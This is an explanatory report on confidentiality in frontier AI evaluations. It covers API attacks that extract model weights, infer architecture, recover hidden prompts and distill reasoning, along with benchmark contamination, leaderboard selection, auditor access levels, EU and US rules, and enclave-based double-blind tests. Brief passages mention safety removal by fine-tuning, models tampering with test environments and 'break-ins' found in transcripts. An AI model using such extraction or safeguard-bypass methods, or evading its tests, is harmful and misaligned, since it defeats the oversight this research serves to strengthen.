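Controlled experiments can measure leaks that leave no public record. In most of them, researchers send prompts to a model through its API, the interface a company offers to outside programs, and work out how much they can learn from the replies.

Someone with this access might recover some of the model's weights, learn design details such as its size, or train another model to imitate its answers. Hurel and colleagues count model theft and "capability reconstruction" as separate risks. Unlike someone who steals the weights, an imitator ends up with a different model, which may match the original only on some tasks.

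### Recovering one layer from output probabilities

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, were the first to extract exact weights from a commercial language model through its API. For each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, such a model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, whose length is called the hidden dimension. The last layer turns this list into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. If a model has a hidden dimension of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for example, its 50,000 scores depend on only 2,048 numbers.

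If the hidden dimension were two, every set of scores would be a mixture of the same two sets, so anyone with two different sets could build all the others. With a hidden dimension of 2,048, every set after the 2,048th can be built from the earlier ones, and finding where this starts reveals the hidden dimension. The collected scores also reveal the last layer, apart from a mathematical transformation that can't be determined from the outputs.

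OpenAI and Google showed users only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, but also let them raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, which was enough to reconstruct the remaining scores. Extracting the last layer of two old OpenAI models, ada and babbage, cost $4 and $12. For two versions of the newer gpt-3.5-turbo, finding the hidden dimension cost about $200 and $800. Carlini and colleagues did not extract the last layers of these versions, but estimated that doing so would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI had given permission for the work and confirmed that the dimensions were right.

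The last layer is a small part of a model. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, it holds about 2 percent of the weights, or about 131 million of roughly seven billion. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now show only the probability of the token the model picked and no longer let users adjust the scores. But Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models expose the top 20 scores, according to *What do your logits know?* (2026).

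### Estimating size from probabilities and timing

Ellis and colleagues designed the NightVision attack for these tighter conditions and tested it on 32 open models, whose true dimensions they could look up. Using one probability per token, it estimated the hidden dimension with an average error of 23 percent. The estimate was within 10 percent for 12 models and exactly right for four.

NightVision also measures how long a model takes to respond. A very long prompt takes more time if the model has more layers or a larger hidden dimension. The researchers measured this relationship on models whose design they knew, then used it to estimate the number of layers and weights in other models. For models with at least three billion weights, the average error was about 53 percent when they supplied the correct hidden dimension. When NightVision used its own estimate of the dimension, the error in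 the number of weights was about 65 percent. An error of that size could make a model with 10 billion weights appear to have 3.5 billion or 16.5 billion.

Smaller models often produced errors above 100 percent. The researchers also ran the models themselves, on a system they had calibrated. A commercial service that spreads many customers' requests over different machines would probably be harder to time.

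Other side signals can reveal a model's layer sizes and the hardware it runs on. Carlini and colleagues mention a 2020 experiment in which an attacker on the same server as a model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) cites work that identified the hardware running models from tiny numerical differences in their outputs. An operator who wanted to hide which chips it used might therefore have to control its models' outputs as well as physical access to the building.

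The same leaks can help a verifier. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes a geometric pattern that a model's last layer creates in its output probabilities. An evaluator who received those probabilities could use the pattern to check whether the company had swapped in another model after the test.

### Outputs that reveal hidden inputs

Probabilities also carry information about the text or image a model is processing. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses them to reconstruct hidden prompts, such as a company's private instructions to its model.

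Outsiders can sometimes learn about a model's input without access to its internals. *What do your logits know?* compared several dozen top scores from the last layer with the same number of scores taken from across all the layers. Both sets revealed about the same amount of information about the input, including background details that a user might expect to stay hidden. The model's full internal activations revealed more. An evaluator that publishes detailed output scores with its results might therefore reveal parts of its unpublished questions.

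Written reasoning can reveal even more. Many companies now hide the reasoning a model produces before its answer, returning it to the user only in encrypted form. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, decoded 315,320 encrypted blocks that people had posted publicly without being able to read them, and found 182 credentials and 367 items of personal data.

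### Training a model to imitate another

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Companies often distill their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused several competitors of distilling its models without permission.

Reasoning is especially useful for training student models, which is one reason companies hide it. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) tested whether hiding it works. They collected answers and short reasoning summaries from GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial OpenAI model, and trained a separate model to write plausible reasoning that would lead to each answer. They then trained two small open models from the Qwen and Llama families on the result. The 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini cost $173.

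The table gives the percentage of problems each student solved on MATH500 (competition mathematics) and JEEBench (mathematics, physics and chemistry).

| Training material | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers only | 68.4 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers with reconstructed reasoning | 76.0 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 19.9 |
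| Answers and reasoning from R1, an open model | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |

Both student models got worse when trained on the answers alone and improved when trained on the reconstructed reasoning. But training on the reasoning that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows openly worked as well or better in three of the four comparisons. The reconstruction also relied on R1, so some of the improvement may have come from R1 rather than from GPT-5.4 mini.

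A version of the experiment that replaced R1 with a much weaker model provides better evidence that the students learned something from GPT-5.4 mini. In that version, Qwen scored 31.6 percent on JEEBench, compared with 19.7 percent when it trained on the weaker model's own reasoning.

Neither student came close to copying its teacher. GPT-5.4 mini solves 85.1 percent of JEEBench, so Qwen closed only about a quarter of the gap between them. On a programming test, Qwen did not improve and Llama got slightly worse.

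Companies could also rewrite a model's reasoning so that people can still follow it but student models learn less from it. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) reports that this weakened students with up to 32 billion weights. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), rewriting hurt stronger students more than weaker ones. However, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a defense can look effective right after distillation but fail once the attacker trains the student further.

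### Why a contracted evaluator is a different risk

The attackers in these experiments could send as many queries as they could pay for, whereas an evaluator usually works under a contract, with its queries limited and logged. A query limit would stop some of the attacks, because they need far more queries or tokens than any ordinary evaluation uses. Extracting ada's last layer took up to 20 million queries. NightVision typically needed about 400 billion tokens, which would cost roughly $300,000 at GPT-5.4 mini's input price.

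A query limit protects much less against distillation, because an evaluator who runs a 500-question test 20 times sends 10,000 queries, as many as Zhang and colleagues used. The company would have to rely on a contract that forbids training on the answers, and on checking the log to see whether the prompts looked like a safety test or a broad collection of training problems.

Contracts work better against a known organization than against strangers, because an evaluator has a reputation to lose, while an anonymous attacker who reaches a limit can open another account. But a contract does not bind someone who steals the evaluator's stored transcripts. These are already a set of questions and answers that the thief could use to train a student model, so the evaluator has reason to delete them when it no longer needs them.

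Restricting access can also make evaluations worse. According to Trask and colleagues, the tests for which evaluators currently seek a model's weights include audits of token probabilities. A company that hides these probabilities to prevent extraction makes such audits harder, including some that look for leaked test questions.

### How much leaked questions inflate scores

In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used probabilities to check whether 31 open models had been trained on two mathematics benchmarks. They compared how well each model predicted the original text and reworded versions of it. A model that does much better on the original wording was probably trained on it.

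About half of the models seemed to have trained on benchmark material, mostly the practice problems that the benchmarks publish for training, which developers may legitimately use. Trask and colleagues cite this result as strong evidence of leakage, but the evidence of training on test problems was weaker. One small model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly continued the text at every point checked in 25 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH.

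The method can also miss leaks. It relies partly on comparing practice problems with test problems, so a model that has seen both may look the same as one that has seen neither.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) avoided this uncertainty by contaminating models on purpose in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million weights from scratch, mixing zero to 3,162 copies of the MATH test into the training data. The models had to write full solutions instead of choosing from a list of answers.

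Up to 10 copies of the problems made little difference to the scores, but at around 100 copies the scores jumped close to the maximum. The models had learned no mathematics, however. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, even models that had seen 316 copies solved almost none.

One hundred copies is a large number, about 2 percent of the training data for the largest of these models and 20 percent for the smallest. A commercial model trains on trillions of tokens, so a few stray copies would be a far smaller share. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies. Schaeffer and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of model size and number of copies, and their models were too small to show whether the smaller share or the larger model size would matter more in a commercial model. They also included the copies from the start of training,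 so the results do not show what a company could gain by training on the questions at the end.

More training on fresh data weakened the effect, and so did longer solutions, which are harder to recite without a mistake. Sampling the models' words more randomly cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about two for the others.

Even one copy of the test in the training data detectably changed the probabilities. Almost all the contaminated models gave the official solutions a higher probability than the researchers estimated any amount of clean training could produce. An evaluator who can see probabilities may therefore detect a leak too small to change the score. An evaluator who sees only answers can still look for a leak by comparing scores on original and reworded questions.

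### Choosing the best of many private attempts

A company can also use a test to choose between versions of a model, as OpenAI could have done with FrontierMath. It needs only each version's score, not the questions, and can choose not to disclose the versions it rejects.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The paper found that Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and submits its own models to the site.

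The best of many scores is usually too high, because some versions get lucky votes. To show this, the researchers submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

The researchers and Arena, which runs the site, disagree about how much a company can gain this way. The researchers estimated from a simulation that testing 10 versions would add about 100 points, though elsewhere they give about 50 points for testing 20. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of votes against the lower-rated one. Arena replied that the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. It put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would disappear as new votes came in. It also pointed out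 that the two scores for the identical model were within each other's margin of error.

The criticism still stands despite that overlap, because a company can exploit random variation by choosing the highest score. If every version's score were as uncertain as those two, and the margins are the usual 95 percent intervals, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 20 points too high on average. That is much less than 100 points, but enough to pass several competitors.

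Arena denies favoring large companies and says any developer may test as many versions as Arena's system can handle. It also argues that helping developers find their best model is good. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first public responses did not address the practice of submitting dozens of models and publishing only the best score. Arena has since said that if a developer tested more than 10 versions at once, it will label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes come in after release.

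On Chatbot Arena, private testing also exposes questions, because the servers of the company testing its model receive what users type. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on such data raised its win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on ArenaHard, a related set of 500 questions. Arena objects that the result does not show what would happen with human voters, because an AI model judges the answers on ArenaHard.

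Selection could matter more in a safety test with a pass mark. Suppose a test has 100 secret questions, a model must get 85 right to pass, and a company has 27 versions that would each get 80 percent right in the long run. Each version has about a 13 percent chance of passing. If the versions make mistakes independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 98 percent. The evaluator can remove this advantage by testing the chosen version again on new questions, but this uses up more of its secret questions. It can also limit the number of attempts or require the company to disclose them all, as Singh and colleagues recommend for Chatbot Arena.

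## How deep evaluators may look: expert consultations and legal rules

A company can prevent many leaks by giving evaluators less access, but a shallow test may miss dangerous behavior. Researchers, AI companies and governments are still working out how to balance secrecy with thorough testing.

### What black-box tests miss

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send prompts and read answers will overlook serious faults. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so auditors have to guess which ones matter.

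White-box access makes the search more efficient. A program can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to an input would alter the output, and follow them toward an input that makes the model misbehave. These prompts often look like gibberish, so a person typing questions would be very unlikely to find them. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. Earlier experiments had shown that a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo a model's safety training. Fine-tuning can therefore show whether a model that refuses to help with a weapon still has the knowledge to do so.

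Casper and colleagues also describe a model that might flatter its users' political views. A black-box auditor can only compare the model's answers to conservatives with its answers to liberals, while a white-box auditor can also test whether a program can distinguish the two groups using the model's internal numerical values. If the auditor finds no program that can, that is stronger evidence that the model will treat the groups alike, although a better program might still find a difference.

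Documents also help auditors. An auditor who has seen the company's test results can concentrate on what the company did not test, and training records may show where a fault came from. Casper and colleagues call access to such documents "outside-the-box" access.

Much of the technical evidence for deep access comes from image classifiers and openly available models. White-box searches on an open model produced attacks that happened to be among the most effective on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2. An auditor can therefore get some of the benefit of deep access without seeing inside the closed model.

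*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that a useful audit needs at least black-box access. This access lets auditors see how a system behaves from its outputs, works on any kind of model, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The position is compatible with the case for deeper access because it leaves open when an audit needs more.

### Three levels of access

Evaluators and companies have lacked common terms for the access evaluators get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, which cover information and time as well as the model itself. Each level includes everything in the one before.

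| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Prompts and answers, written reasoning, versions without safety training or filters | System prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model), outline of training topics and safeguards | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Token probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, responses of safety filters | Detailed methods behind the company's own tests | At least 20 working days | Large improvements in capability |
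| AL3 (white-box) | Internal values, gradients, full access to safety filters | Full internal test reports, detailed breakdown of training data | More than 20 working days | Step changes in capability, or when release depends on the result |

Some evaluators have received less access than even AL1. For example, outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already provide AL2, and point out that some companies have offered parts of it, such as fine-tuning and token probabilities. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

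AL3 does not require a company to hand over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor's analysis runs on the company's servers and the auditor receives only the results. The company still has to check the results, because some combinations of weights and internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. In another arrangement, the auditor develops tests on a mock model and submits them to run on the real one, which protects the model but gives the company the tests.

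An auditor needs more than access to a model to judge a whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a separate scale of "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how far outsiders can rely on an audit's conclusions.

| Assurance level | What the auditor relies on | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the company's own statements, over a few weeks | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
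| AAL-2 | Mostly direct evidence, gathered over months | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Access to all the company's activities over several years | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Checks on hardware and tamper-evident records, by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

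The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes AAL-4 as infeasible today and its own cost estimates as loose and very uncertain.

Audits that provide higher assurance expose secrets well beyond the model, including meeting notes, incident reports, and records of how the company uses its computers. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that auditors work on monitored devices or on the company's premises, and that different auditors examine different parts of the business so that fewer people see everything. Those who mishandle secrets should face liability and professional sanctions. The test environment should also stop the company from watching or influencing the tests.

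### The case for restricting access

Developers worry that evaluators will expose expensive research to competitors or help attackers. Token probabilities can reveal a model's dimensions, and Charnock and colleagues cite work suggesting that internal values and gradients could help someone recover parts of the model, or even its weights. Fine-tuning tests show how to remove safeguards. A malicious evaluator could use a version without safety training to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think companies can probably control the risk.

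Hurel and colleagues tried to map these dangers systematically in a May 2026 study for RUSI. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of AI companies. Google, which develops closed models and so has a stake in the subject, supported the project, but the researchers argue against blanket restrictions and call access essential to meaningful evaluation.

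The study names seven risks:

- **Model theft:** someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the company's methods to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model, for example by adding a hidden flaw.
- **Safety bypass:** someone gets around the safeguards with carefully written prompts.
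- **Accidental exposure:** an error makes sensitive material available.
- **Credential compromise:** someone steals an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** an evaluator's access continues after it should have ended.

A matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to these risks and to "weaponization", the use of a model to cause harm. The row for read-only access to a model's internals looks like this:

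| Risk | Rating | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | High | Copying the weights or the architecture |
| Capability reconstruction | Medium | Learning design patterns that support other attacks |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | None given |
| Safety bypass | Medium | Using knowledge of the internals to defeat safeguards |
| Weaponization | Medium | Using the same knowledge to plan attacks |
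| Accidental exposure | High | Leaving the weights in badly configured cloud storage |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Stealing a login to the research environment |
| Access persistence | Not applicable | None given |

"High" means that an attack would be significantly harder without this kind of access, not that an evaluator is likely to steal the model. The row also combines arrangements that range from viewing a few selected internal values to reading all the weights. Someone who sees a few values through a controlled interface has no file of weights to copy, so "high" overstates the risk of theft in that case. The last entry is puzzling, because a forgotten account that can read the weights would be valuable to a thief, and the study says elsewhere that persistent access increases the danger for every access type.

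The ratings are expert judgments, not measured frequencies. Hurel and colleagues call them "merely indicative" and say that some threats are hypothetical. They want evaluators and companies to collect data on actual problems and revise the matrix. Until then, the matrix is more useful as a checklist for designing an evaluation than as evidence that a given level of access is too dangerous.

The matrix has no column for the risk that a company learns an evaluator's questions. Some of the study's recommended controls, including recording evaluators' sessions and reviewing the pattern of their queries, would increase that risk.

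In their RUSI study, Hurel and colleagues borrow the labels AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues but define them differently. Charnock and colleagues put the model's unedited reasoning and its system prompt in AL1, while Hurel and colleagues put both in AL2. Anyone drafting a contract for "AL1 access" would have to specify which definition applies.

### What EU law allows and protects

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access up to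 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out how deep such an evaluation may go. Depending on the evaluation's purpose, the European Commission may ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, and for every level of access the company's own employees have. The regulation took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

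The regulation also covers leaks from the evaluators to the company. The Commission may order a company to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do, where this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. This is stronger protection for test questions than most private evaluators can negotiate. However, the company still runs the servers, so evaluators can't be sure from the order alone that logging is off.

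Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to respect the company's trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, and must keep them secure and delete them once no longer needed. The 2026 regulation extends these duties to the experts the Commission appoints. Before appointing an expert, the Commission assesses their security arrangements and checks for business ties to AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. It can dismiss an expert who fails to protect secrets.

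Some information may be shared more widely in a case that could end in a fine. A company has a right to defend itself, so its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the Commission's unredacted file, which may include other companies' secrets. The Commission has to approve the terms, and the lawyers may not show the documents to their client. If they go to work for that company or another in the same market within three years of the investigation, they have to tell the Commission. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

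Most outside evaluations will probably take place under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI instead. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. As Hurel and colleagues report, signatories promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but the code doesn't define "sufficient". Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring at least AL1 and usually at least 20 working days, but accept that others may read it differently. The code also leaves open who counts as a suitable evaluator, and the European Commission has been consulting experts on requirements for evaluators' independence and qualifications.

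The Commission can also get access by negotiation. PPC Land (2026) reports that on June 1, 2026, ten weeks before the new regulation took effect, the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Claude Mythos.

### Voluntary audits in the United States

The White House has relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2, 2026 invited companies to submit their most powerful models for federal review up to 30 days before release. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that the order highlights confidentiality and the risk of insider leaks.

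The government kept the detailed rules for this review private. *Fortune* (2026) reported in August that the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed records of who used them. It also quoted an Axios report that "employees would be limited from accessing models". *Fortune* took "employees" to mean the company's own staff. Limiting their access would be an unusual restriction on a developer during an outside check.

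On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a separate, voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. They face no penalty for missing the deadline, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

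*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set dates in January for standards on internal controls and for board reviews. None of these dates settles how much an auditor may see or what it must keep secret. Unless the government adds rules, each company can negotiate those terms with the auditor it hires. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force.

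### What contracts and vetting can do

A contract can forbid evaluators from copying a model and require them to report breaches and delete what they received. Hurel and colleagues also recommend screening evaluators' staff and closing their accounts automatically when the work ends. These measures remove some opportunities for a leak and make it easier to punish whoever is responsible.

But none of these safeguards can prove that nobody made a copy. An evaluator can show that it wiped a disk, but not that it had no second disk. Screening may reveal a criminal record or a conflict of interest, but it is little help in predicting what someone will do next year. An auditor working on the company's premises can't easily take away a terabyte of weights, but can remember a useful design choice, just as a visitor to a source-code reading room can remember a flaw.

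Even with a contract, blame for a leak is also hard to assign. If several evaluators receive identical copies of a model, a leaked copy will not show which of them it came from. Even if the source were known, an evaluator that earns $600,000 from an audit could hardly compensate a company for a stolen model that cost far more to develop.

Deleting records also prevents an evaluator from rechecking them when someone finds a new kind of problem. Anthropic discovered some of its models' break-ins only by searching old transcripts. One compromise would be to encrypt the transcripts and keep them on the company's premises, with the evaluator holding the key.

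Casper and colleagues argue that such safeguards could still reduce the risk to a level companies already accept. Financial auditors see valuable secrets under confidentiality agreements, professional standards and laws against using inside information for personal gain. AI companies also regularly hire researchers from one another, so their own employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor. This comparison is weaker for weights, because a company may let very few employees copy them, and each auditor with the same access would add to that number.

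### When secrecy protects a company from scrutiny

Companies also have reasons besides the risk of theft to restrict audits. A thorough audit may reveal poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage a company's reputation or lead to lawsuits. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They also warn that a weak audit can be worse than none if it persuades regulators and the public to trust an unsafe system.

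Confidential terms can hide how weak an audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that companies usually negotiate access privately and can influence what evaluators examine, when, and what they publish. Epoch's contract with OpenAI, for instance, kept the funding of FrontierMath secret until OpenAI announced o3's score. Casper and colleagues want every audit to disclose what access the auditors had and which methods they used. Readers could then see whether a clean result came from a week of prompting or months of white-box tests, without learning the company's secrets.

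Governments can invite the same suspicion. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups argued in a letter to President Trump that the unpublished framework of rules for federal model reviews "must be public" (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The government could publish the procedure without publishing its test questions or anything about the models.

In cases that could lead to a fine, EU law lets the Commission require a company to justify its secrecy claim for each document or passage and to provide a version that others can read. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. The Commission can also disclose a genuine secret when there is an overriding interest in doing so, but it must give the company at least a week to object.

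For private audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an "adverse inference" when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do. That would discourage refusals, but a company protecting a real secret can look like one hiding a fault, much as Iraq's obstruction of inspectors looked like proof of weapons. The paper therefore also calls for independent arbitration, so that someone other than the company or its auditor decides whether a refusal was justified.

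## Trials of AI evaluation inside protected hardware

Under contracts and secrecy laws, each side of an AI evaluation still has to rely on the other's honesty. A double-blind evaluation reduces that reliance by running the test inside a secure enclave. On August 27, 2026, Isaac and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced what they called the first such tests of a company's own secret model.

### From launch to shutdown

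Trask and colleagues describe the procedure behind those tests, though the tests did not follow it exactly. The company gathers its model's weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its questions and any code for analyzing the answers. One of them then launches an enclave, usually on a machine rented from a cloud provider. Whoever launches the enclave pays for it and can switch it off, but has no other privileges.

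The enclave needs an operating system with no remote login, keyboard, mouse or screen. An ordinary one lets an administrator log in remotely, so one side could change the program after the other had checked it. PySyft, a free program from OpenMined, runs on top of the operating system and handles uploads, approvals and results.

As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next, from the firmware up to PySyft. The enclave also creates a temporary pair of encryption keys and puts the public key in its attestation. Without the key there, someone could show a user a valid attestation from a genuine enclave and then collect the user's data on a different computer.

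Each party requests the attestation for itself and sends a random number that the reply must include, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.

The two sides also must write compatible programs without seeing each other's material. Each can upload a mock version of its material for the other to test with, such as a fake model that accepts questions in the right format. They then send the real weights, questions and code through encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.

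Both parties must approve the code before it runs. The enclave then runs it, sends the results to one or both parties as they agreed beforehand, and shuts down.

Who receives the results, and in how much detail, affects both sides' secrets. A company that got its model's answers could often guess the questions, and an evaluator that gets every answer learns more about the model than one that gets only a total score.

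### Why outsiders should be able to rebuild the software

The hashes in an attestation are useful only if someone can connect them to source code that people can read. As with the programs governments review in reading rooms, this requires a reproducible build, one that gives the same file every time.

An evaluator without the staff to rebuild the software can rely on someone else's rebuild. Every honest rebuilder gets the same result, so any one of them can expose substituted software by publishing the mismatch.

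The lowest layers remain closed because Intel and AMD do not publish the code that runs inside their processors. Trask and colleagues argue that this adds little risk, since users already depend on the same manufacturer to vouch for the chip. Every customer also gets the same code, so a cloud operator can't use it to target a particular customer.

Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could also help contain dangerous models. If a model tampered with its test environment, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. But in the procedure they describe, the enclave hashes software as it loads, so later changes in memory would go unnoticed without continued checks.

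### Approving code that stays secret

Both sides are supposed to read all the code before it runs, but the code can itself be secret. A company's code may reveal how its model works, and an evaluator's code may reveal what the evaluator is looking for.

Trask and colleagues get around this problem by breaking the code into small pieces. A secret model is an arrangement of ordinary operations from free software libraries, such as adding and multiplying tables of numbers. The company can hide this arrangement. A program called syft-restrict then confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, or allowlist, and that none of these operations can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator cannot read the hidden code but knows that it cannot send the questions out.

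The evaluator can redact its own code in the same way, but its allowlist has to be stricter because the evaluator receives the results. Hidden code could copy the weights into those results and steal the model without using the network. Trask and colleagues say that the operations on the evaluator's list must not leak the company's secrets, but they don't explain how to choose such operations. Even simple addition can carry a weight into a result. A company would probably also want to limit the size and format of the results.

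### The 2024 pilot and the 2026 trials

In 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute rehearsed an earlier version of this procedure with public material, while the 2026 trials used real secrets on both sides.

| | 2024 pilot | 2026 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, which is public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights are secret |
| Questions | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Unpublished prompts from MLCommons and from Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
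| Protected hardware | AMD processor and Nvidia H100 | Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 (in the MLCommons trial) |
| Cloud operator | Microsoft | Google |
| Who verified the attestation | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google |
| Code the other side could inspect | All of it, including the model's architecture | Not all of Google's code |
| Who received the model's answers | The researcher who started the run | The evaluator |

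AVERI, the auditing institute that published *Frontier AI Auditing*, ran the first of the 2026 trials. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety test made by the industry consortium MLCommons, which keeps a reserve of prompts that no model has ever processed. The questions covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute then used its own prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

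Google saw neither the questions nor the answers in either trial, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. In the first trial, only AVERI decrypted the answers, and its staff graded them. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with written findings and a few figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

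These arrangements disclosed more than a score alone would. Trask and colleagues' diagram of the method shows only overall results leaving the enclave, but AVERI's graders needed the full answers. The confidential report could also reveal the evaluator's secrets to the company. An evaluator that wants a company to fix a fault has to describe it, and a detailed description may reveal the question that exposed it.

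None of the organizations published a score for Gemini, so outsiders know that the procedure works in practice but not whether Gemini did worse on secret questions than on familiar ones. That comparison would show whether the secrecy had made the result more trustworthy.

*Double Blind Evals* has 30 authors, half of whom list Google as an affiliation. Trask lists both Google and OpenMined. MINT Research reports that AVERI took no payment for its work, although AVERI accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and several other companies.

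Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacle to wider use, but do not report how long these took in 2026. Even in the 2024 pilot, which involved no secrets and had everyone on the same call, participants spent most of the session agreeing on what to run. They asked for something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser, which indicates that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it.

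### When the model's owner also runs the cloud

Enclaves protect users from the cloud operator, assuming the operator does not collude with the chip's manufacturer. The operator normally gains little from reading a customer's data. In the 2026 trials, however, Google both ran the cloud and owned the model, so the operator was the company with the strongest motive to read the evaluation questions.

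Intel and Nvidia were still separate companies, so the assumption could hold even then. However, Trask and colleagues disclose three weaknesses that increased AVERI's dependence on Google:

- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.
- Outsiders could not reproduce the enclave's operating system. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process, but each build uses a private signing key that nobody else has.
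- AVERI could not inspect some of the code that ran Gemini, and no allowlist restricted it. Rewriting it with open-source parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted it.

If Google had chosen to deceive, it might therefore have been able to vouch for an enclave running different software without Intel's or Nvidia's help. Nothing suggests that it did.

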